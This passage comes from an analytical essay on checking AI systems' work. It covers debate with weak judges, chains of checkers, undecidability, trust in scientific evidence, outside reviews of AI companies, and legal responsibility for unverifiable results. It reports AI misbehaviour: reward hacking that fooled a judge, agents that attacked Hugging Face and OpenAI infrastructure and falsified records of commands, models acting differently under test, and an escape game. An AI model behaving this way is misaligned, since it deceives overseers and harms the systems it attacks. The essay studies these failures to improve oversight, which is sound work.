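*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, where a weak judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, using programming and logic problems with known solutions. With three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a scale that weighs right and wrong answers equally, though a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7 points for one pair. Adding a critic made no significant difference with the other two pairs. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong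 ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Human judges also benefited. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement about subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges were deliberately given a mistaken view of the subject at the start. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement, though guessing would score 50%. A single consultant made no significant difference. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but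 that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. When several people voted, with more confident votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were less encouraging. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges that discussed their verdicts, the minority gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

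Developers mostly want debate for training, where a model has many chances to learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic to attack the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%.

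This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic won with spurious objections.

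In both the programming and the mathematics experiments, the researchers could tell that debate was working because they had an answer key. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge, but that check also requires questions with known answers. Debate can make a weak judge considerably better, but measuring how good the judge has become still depends on cases that somebody can label, which may differ from those where people most need help.

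### A chain of checkers

A checker that can't evaluate a much stronger system might still be able to evaluate a slightly stronger one. In *nested oversight*, people start with a weak model that they trust and use it to check a somewhat stronger model. If that model passes, they use it to check the next, and so on. This gives the chain of checkers a definite starting point, but the method works only if every check is reliable.

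Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work using Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the system under supervision has a rating of $E_H$ in some game of deception and the checker has $E_G$, the checker wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A checker 400 points behind therefore wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%. Suppose neither role has a built-in advantage, and we split this gap into two steps of 200 points. The checker wins each step 24% of the time but wins both only 5.8% of the time, so the extra step lowers the chance of success. Now suppose the game favours the checker by 400 points, because hiding a fault is harder than finding one. One step then succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. Adding steps makes each check easier but creates more chances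 to fail. In this example, even the best chain fails 42% of the time.

Engels and colleagues measured these advantages by having language models play four games: debate, Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), a programming game in which one model hid a fault in a program and another had to notice it, and an escape game in which a model played an AI trying to escape from a company. They then calculated the best chain's success rate for a system 400 points above the trusted model in general ability. The rate was 10.0% in the programming game, 9.4% in the escape game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses wins half the time. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

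These numbers are rough. The researchers told the models to deceive, the games were simple, and the models are now old. They also never ran a whole chain, but calculated its success from single games by assuming that the links are independent. That assumption may not hold, because a fault that one checker misses might affect how well the next one works. Kenton and colleagues' experiment resembles a single link with a more realistic task. When they made the judge weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, though an extra round of debate made up for this.

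Even with a chain, people need some other kind of evidence to trust the first model, and they would be much safer if they could also test the later models directly, for example on problems with known answers.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that all such efforts must fail for mathematical reasons. The argument starts with the halting problem. Suppose a program H could correctly tell whether any program eventually stops on any input. Someone could then write a program D that uses H to check whether a given program would stop if run on its own code. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is run on its own code, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't. So H is wrong about D, and no program like H can exist.

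In 1953, Henry Rice extended the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Rice's theorem shows that no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. This includes safety. For any program X, one can write a new program that runs X in isolation and then, if X stops, deletes a hospital's records. The new program does harm exactly if X stops, so a perfect safety checker for all programs would also solve the halting problem.

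Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies this to the regress of checkers. The argument concerns systems that can run any computation and rewrite their own code:

1. To check everything that such a system might do, a supervisor must be able to represent it, so the supervisor must be equally general.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of this kind will keep a safety property after it rewrites itself.
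3. So no algorithm can certify that the supervisor will keep working correctly, and adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level.
4. So no tower of supervisors, however tall, can certify that the original system will stay safe.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions, and it means that no single method answers all of them correctly. For one particular supervisor, the answer is yes or no, and someone may well be able to prove which. For example, nobody can write a program that decides for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" once and exits will stop.

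Step 1 is also doubtful, because a verifier can be much weaker than the system it checks if that system has to help. The sum-check verifier does only a little arithmetic, and a proof kernel is far simpler than the AI whose proofs it checks. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version in which an AI must prove that an action is safe before taking it, and objects that the AI would have to give up safe actions it can't prove safe. That is a real drawback, but an acceptable one in many settings. Rice's theorem allows a checker that never approves an unsafe program, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know". Developers can also write a program with its proof in mind. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification.

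Many questions with a built-in limit also fall outside Rice's theorem. Nobody has a general way to tell whether a program ever stops, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it that long. Real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check all of a machine's possible states, as Gumbau Mezquita accepts for any single fixed system. But even 300 bits of memory have $2^{300}$ possible states, so exhaustive checking is infeasible for actual AI systems. A lung-scan model that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each scan will certainly stop, but there are far too many possible scans to test them all.

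Undecidability matters more in practice when a system keeps changing. A proof about one version doesn't cover the next, and no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary change will preserve the proved property. People would have to check each new version or allow only kinds of changes they have proved safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any fixed plan of finite tests, there is a system that passes every test and misbehaves everywhere else. But the proof constructs that system using the test plan. If the testers draw their cases at random from real use, and the system can't tell which ones they will examine, the rule of three still applies, so a long run of clean tests puts a statistical upper bound on how often the system misbehaves. Undecidability theorems don't rule out this kind of assurance, although a model that recognises tests is uncomfortably close to the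 system in the proof.

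## Taking a verifier's word

Someone who reads that an AI system passed 30,000 tests has usually not run any of them. A hospital that buys an AI scan reader didn't collect the biopsies used to test it, and the patient has probably never seen the test report. For nearly everyone, verification means believing someone else who has checked. This can be reasonable, since people learn most of what they know from others, but whether it is depends on who checked and what they could see.

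### Hardwig's physicists

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long certain short-lived particles last. None of them could have done all the work alone. Each accepted the others' parts without redoing them, and Hardwig argued that this was rational. His principle was roughly that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it too. A doesn't need to know B's reasons, or even be able to understand them.

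Koskinen explains that Hardwig saw only two options: either the group alone knows the result, or each physicist knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of the justification. In a later paper, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

Hardwig's principle works only if B has good reasons. A physicist who doubts the result can ask the colleague who calibrated the detector how she did it, and she can show her records. Hardly anyone asks, but people who know that somebody might ask tend to be more careful, and the records help others trace a mistake. Training and peer review also help keep trust from being blind, though they depend on trust too, because somebody has to believe that the reviewer read the paper. Among scientists, the chain of checkers ends with people who can explain what they did and who would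 suffer if they had cheated.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't fit this arrangement:

1. Scientists have to depend on work that they can't check themselves.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust whoever did the work. Trust means more than expecting good results. A colleague can betray it, for example by faking data, and others can hold her responsible.
3. Scientists may depend on an instrument that they don't understand if somebody they trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
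4. An essentially opaque AI system can't take responsibility for its results.
5. Nobody understands such a system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it.
6. So the accepted account of trust in science can't justify depending on such a system.

Koskinen's conclusion is about the account of trust. Koskinen doesn't claim that the results are false or that scientists should stop using AI, and agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests a hypothesis that people then establish without it. The argument therefore applies to results that people accept because the system produced them, such as an AlphaFold structure that nobody will measure, but not to factorisations or Lean proofs.

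The argument also applies to value judgments. Anyone who classifies spots on lung scans has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed tumour. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt has argued that scientists must trust their colleagues to make such choices acceptably. The engineers behind an opaque scan reader can choose its final threshold and defend their choice. But training may also have made the model more likely to report a tumour in smokers than in non-smokers with the same spot, without anyone having chosen that difference.

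Koskinen answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that scientists don't accept a colleague's hunch as a justification. The colleague has to give grounds that others can examine.

This argument was stronger when Koskinen made it in 2023. A current language model can also give grounds for its answer, such as measurements and a written argument that a molecule should bind to a protein. A chemist who has checked these no longer depends on the model. Koskinen's argument still applies to systems that give only an answer, and to written arguments that are too long or difficult for anyone to check.

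### Can anyone answer for the system?

One reply is that AI is just another instrument. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and astronomers who use the Hubble telescope trust the people who maintain it. The philosopher Ronald Giere described Hubble as part of a large system of machines and people in which only the people are responsible. Each piece of equipment has someone whose job is to know whether it works.

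Koskinen objects that nobody can do this job for a neural network. In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that makes image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. The classifiers' developers had no list of such weaknesses to give users, and even after the discovery it was not entirely clear why the patch worked.

But scientists have relied on instruments before anyone understood them well. Galileo was using a telescope in 1609, two years before Johannes Kepler published a good theory of how its lenses formed an image. Galileo won people over partly by letting them look at distant ships and buildings that they could later see up close, so they had good reason to trust the telescope on Earth. They could still fairly question whether it was as reliable for Jupiter's moons, because nobody could go there to compare. Premise 3 therefore seems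 too strict, although an instrument that nobody understands has a track record only for things that people can check another way.

Another reply is that we can trust the people who tested the system. Suppose a team tests an AI scan reader on 1,000 scans with biopsy results and finds 50 mistakes. The team can explain how it chose the scans and who examined the tissue. Hardwig's principle then gives the rest of us good reason to believe that the scan reader is right about 95% of similar scans. But if a patient asks why the scan reader reported a tumour in *her* lung, the team can only tell her the success rate, whereas a radiologist could point to the spot on the scan.

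Koskinen thinks this isn't enough, because the process stays opaque however well people test it. That seems too demanding. A scientist can limit the claim to what the team can defend, that a reader with a 5% error rate reported a tumour, and let others decide whether that is good enough. This reply fails if new scans don't resemble the tested ones, or if the testers took their labels from another AI that nobody checked, because then the team can't defend the error rate either.

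Durán and Formanek would do without trust altogether and rely on the system's reliability. Koskinen objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible. On its own, this objection shows only that the two accounts disagree. A reliabilist could answer that scientists need to trust colleagues because colleagues can lie and cut corners, while a thermometer only has to be accurate because it can't do either.

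This is a good answer for AlphaFold but a weaker one for an AI agent, which may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. An agent may also alter its own records, as agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

Some philosophers also treat a scientist and her AI as a single agent, so that she answers for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require her to be able to notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen points out that she would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement because people don't monitor their own memories either. But historians don't accept memories as evidence without checking them. The scientist can accept liability for a wrong result and still have no idea why the result should be right.

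The best of these replies relies heavily on the testers. When the evidence belongs to an AI company, though, the company may limit what the testers can examine and publish. The public then has to rely on both the testers' judgment and the company's choice of what to show them.

### OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack a list of seven questions. According to Redwood Research, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. In the full report, published by METR (2026), the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

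Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, though the investigators write that they focused "mostly" on that week. Earlier incidents had occurred during training, and agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI covered the wider story in its own 37-page report. The public therefore has a 91-page outside account of one week, but must mostly rely on OpenAI's account for the rest.

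Critics objected to these dates, and to a list of questions that left out why the agents had behaved this way and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Answers to those two questions would help predict the next incident. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI could refuse to let the same people investigate again.

OpenAI had planned for only two days of work, but to its credit, it invited the investigators back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete. It also let them disclose the limits of their investigation, so a careful reader can tell what they didn't examine. But someone who hears only that there was an "independent investigation of the attack" would probably assume it covered much more.

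### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the danger from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

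METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated a key field. METR was a useful verifier here because it had evidence that Anthropic hadn't chosen. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have known how poor METR thought the company's argument was.

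Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October, and their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers write that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

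That doubt is reasonable given what they had, because someone who reads a company's report can find bad arguments in it but can't find an incident the company overlooked. But the internal version did contain examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An example shows how much access can matter. Suppose 20 out of 100 AI companies have a serious hidden problem, and reviewers never report a problem that isn't there. Reviewers with full access find 16 of the 20 problems and write 84 favourable reviews, of which 4 (about 5%) are wrong. Reviewers who see only the companies' own reports find 6 of the problems and write 94 favourable reviews, of which 14 (about 15%) are wrong.

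If the companies can veto reviews but publish all the favourable ones, these percentages stay the same. The veto hides the bad reviews, and the public can't tell a company that blocked a review from one that was never reviewed. Announcing every review before it starts would largely solve this, but it would not help if reviewers had softened a criticism to avoid a veto.

### An assessment with most of the key evidence missing

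For its next assessment, METR had far better access but could publish much less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

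METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can at least argue about the benchmark figures. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

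But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the missing evidence were a single clear measurement, readers would only have to trust that METR had reported it correctly. Because the evidence takes judgment to interpret, they would want a second team to look at it, and Anthropic's redactions prevent that. It is as if Hardwig's physicist had good reasons for her calibration but had promised the detector's manufacturer never to reveal them.

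Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a report meant to warn people about rapid progress shouldn't help speed it up. But it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

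Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. The letter asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is right, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and the committee would need expert help to understand the material. Even then, most people would have to take the committee's word as well as METR's. But the committee would have its own reasons for examining the material, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic for future work.

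Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how a public version can be true and still leave out something important. In it, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

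METR had seen the private version when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

### Evaluators inside the company

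Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It is therefore giving outside evaluators deep access and having them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

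*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, describes the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company has given up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

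These terms are much better than those of the misalignment review. But METR's assessment of 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, says Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information in it. METR started that work in August, so the older terms may still have applied. The new promise will mean more once METR has published an assessment under the narrower categories.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a bank can't dismiss its regulator. In September, when Anthropic had promised this kind of access but not yet published the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff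 have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

The October terms address some of this criticism, since METR can now publish a harsh assessment without Anthropic's permission, but they don't change who controls access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment, but it needs access to frontier models to assess them, and it could still lose that access by offending a developer.

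METR's findings still have some value. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in two reviews, one of them subject to a veto, so its dependence on Anthropic has clearly not silenced it. Anthropic would also attract a lot of suspicion if it expelled evaluators who had just criticised it. But a company with something terrible to hide might prefer that suspicion to being found out, and independent evaluation matters most in that case. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would remove the problem, as long as companies also couldn't choose their evaluators.

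### What more access would fix

Better access would have solved several problems in these cases. The Hugging Face investigators could have traced the attack to its origin and run experiments on the research model behind most of it. Jurkovic and colleagues could have searched Anthropic's records for incidents missing from the Risk Report. A second team could have examined the redacted evidence about the pace of research and said whether it agreed with METR.

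Even with unlimited access, the three Hugging Face investigators would have needed AI analysts. The records themselves may also be false. Redwood Research reports that in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These changes were small, but even a complete copy of the transcripts would contain them. A laptop and an office at Anthropic also wouldn't help METR read what a neural network has learned, or tell how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

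Evaluators also need skill, and their tests should be repeatable, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An assessment is hard to repeat when only one team may see the evidence, but other people could still test the team. Suppose a regulator secretly planted 20 problems in a company's models and records, such as a model trained to sabotage certain tasks or a deleted incident report, and the evaluators found 15. Without seeing any confidential evidence, the public could then estimate that the evaluators catch about 75% of such problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The evaluators might do worse on real problems, especially ones that nobody had thought to plant.

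## Who answers for a result that nobody could check

People often have to act on results they can't verify. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to choose between three chemotherapy plans for each cancer patient. A trial could show whether patients do better overall when doctors follow the AI. But nobody can check its choice for one woman, because nobody will see how she would have done on the other two plans. If she dies, her family may want to know why the hospital followed the AI, whether anyone will compensate them, and whether she could have objected.

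### Answerability, liability and contestability

Answerability is the duty and the ability to justify having relied on a result. A hospital that relies on an AI is answerable if it has to explain why and one of its doctors can point to a trial in which patients lived longer when their doctors followed the AI. Liability is the duty to pay for the harm a result causes, with or without fault. Contestability is the affected person's power to challenge a decision and make somebody reconsider it.

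An institution can explain a decision, pay for the harm it causes, or reconsider it without doing the other two. The judges of a country's highest court publish their reasons, but the losing side can usually neither sue them nor appeal. An insurer could pay a fixed sum to everyone an AI harmed without explaining or reconsidering anything. An exam board could let any pupil who dislikes a machine's mark ask a teacher to re-mark the paper, but refuse to explain the first mark or pay for any harm it did.

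A result is hardest to contest when nobody can check it. The cancer patient could ask for a second opinion, but neither the AI nor the second doctor could show that the other was wrong. Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that courts and citizens can't meaningfully challenge government action unless they can understand it and find out who is responsible for it. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

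### The responsibility gap

In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't always predict what the machines will do, and so lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. A similar argument applies to results that nobody can check:

1. A person is to blame for a harmful mistake only if she could have known about it.
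2. If nobody could check a result, nobody could have known that it was mistaken.
3. So nobody is to blame for the harm.

Premise 1 is too narrow. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend can't know a lorry is coming, but she knows she can't see, and we blame her for overtaking anyway. Similarly, the hospital couldn't know the AI had chosen the wrong plan, but it could know whether anyone had tested the AI, so any fault lies in the decision to rely on the AI.

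Whether that decision was careless depends on the risk and the alternatives. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution when

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. If a $50 check would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $1 million loss, then $P \times L$ is $100, and it is careless to skip the check. If no check is feasible, the remaining precaution is not to use the system, and its burden is whatever benefit the system would have brought. Suppose 30 in 100 patients die on the AI's plans, and 35 in 100 used to die on plans that doctors chose alone. Giving up the AI would then cost five lives per 100 patients, so the hospital isn't careless to use it. But if nobody has measured these death rates, the hospital can't give this defence.

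On this view, nobody was at fault if the hospital had good evidence and the patient was unlucky, just as nobody need be at fault when a well-tested drug has a rare side effect. That seems right. It is more troubling if the hospital trusted the regulator, the regulator trusted the vendor's tests, and the vendor trusted labels from another company. Each may have acted reasonably on what the others said, even though nobody had good evidence.

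Another reply is that a law can make somebody pay without proof of fault. Lawmakers could place this liability on the company that profits from the system, which can also insure itself and improve the product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or link is likely, a court can presume that defect or link.

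Even this may not help the cancer patient's family. Suppose the best possible plans would have led to 25 deaths per 100 patients instead of 30, and the law made the AI's maker liable for the extra five. Nobody could tell which five those were. Each family could show only a 1 in 6 chance that the AI's choice caused the death, so all 30 would lose if courts required them to prove that it more likely than not did. A court could instead award each family a sixth of its loss, which would make the maker pay the right total. English judges rejected this kind of compensation for lost chances of survival in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

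A stricter reply is that people have a duty not to use what nobody can check, so anyone who does is to blame for the consequences. Some workers already follow a rule like this. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, who checked AI drafts before clients saw them and kept some decisions for themselves. But a general duty would forbid too much. Nobody can check a human doctor's choice of chemotherapy for a particular patient either, and the patient needs some treatment. A duty not to rely on unchecked results is easier to defend if it applies only when a mistake would be serious, the system has no measured record on similar cases, and the person who would suffer has no say.

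### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the blame for an opaque system's failure often falls on the nearest human, whereas the responsibility gap suggests that nobody will take it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

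One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that calling the crash pilot error ignores how automation had weakened their skills and then handed them control at the worst moment.

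The nearest human can also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could probably have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. How much blame an operator deserves depends on whether she had the time, the information and the authority to prevent the mistake.

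### The Post Office prosecutions

Britain's sub-postmasters, who run local post office branches, had almost none of this control over Horizon, the accounting system the Post Office introduced from 1999. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office made sub-postmasters cover these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer was operating properly before using a document it had produced. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating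 correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, quotes the commission's assurance that "such a regime would work fairly". Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the commission had generalised from breath-test devices, which are much simpler than a national accounting network.

A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Horizon's maker, Fujitsu, held that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for fuller records of Horizon's faults before her trial but didn't get them. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

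Misra therefore couldn't feasibly check Horizon, but the Post Office could. In December 2019, after a group of sub-postmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser examined the system's faults in detail and concluded that they could have caused apparent shortfalls. By then, according to Bentham's Gaze, courts had convicted hundreds of people. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. For years, the sub-postmasters had suffered the consequences of Horizon's mistakes without any real power to contest them, while the Post Office didn't have to justify relying on Horizon.

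The presumption still appears to be in force in December 2026. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the bill in February 2026. In March she proposed replacing the presumption with a more flexible rule. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew that amendment too, because the government planned to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* changed many of those rules, with most changes taking effect on 5 October, but not the parts on expert evidence or hearsay.

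Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that this approach "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. He also listed countries with stricter rules, including France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

The usual argument for the presumption is that almost every case now involves phone records, emails or camera footage, and prosecutors can't prove that every device worked. Chakrabarti's second amendment largely met this argument. It would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and otherwise required the court to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. But judges would have to interpret "cannot reasonably be challenged" carefully. If the phrase covered evidence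 that a defendant merely lacked the means to challenge, courts would scrutinize the most opaque systems least. In the debate that Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system that made it.

Restoring section 69 would help less in cases involving AI than in cases like Horizon. The section required proof that the computer was operating properly, but an AI trained on faulty labels can operate as its designers intended and still give the wrong answer. For AI, courts need evidence of how often the system is right in similar cases.

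### DNA software and its source code

Defendants in the United States have faced a similar problem with software that interprets DNA. A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people, with some of it missing. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix estimate how strongly the sample points to the defendant by calculating a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{defendant contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{defendant did not contribute})}.$$

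A likelihood ratio of one million means that the DNA data are a million times more probable if a person contributed to the sample than if he did not. Laboratories can mix DNA from volunteers and test whether the program gives higher ratios to the people who contributed, but no experiment shows whether a particular ratio should have been a million or a thousand.

A ratio of a million implies that at most about one in a million non-contributors would get a ratio that high. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take about three million independent comparisons with known non-contributors. A laboratory can compare a few hundred real mixtures with a huge number of profiles, but those comparisons aren't independent.

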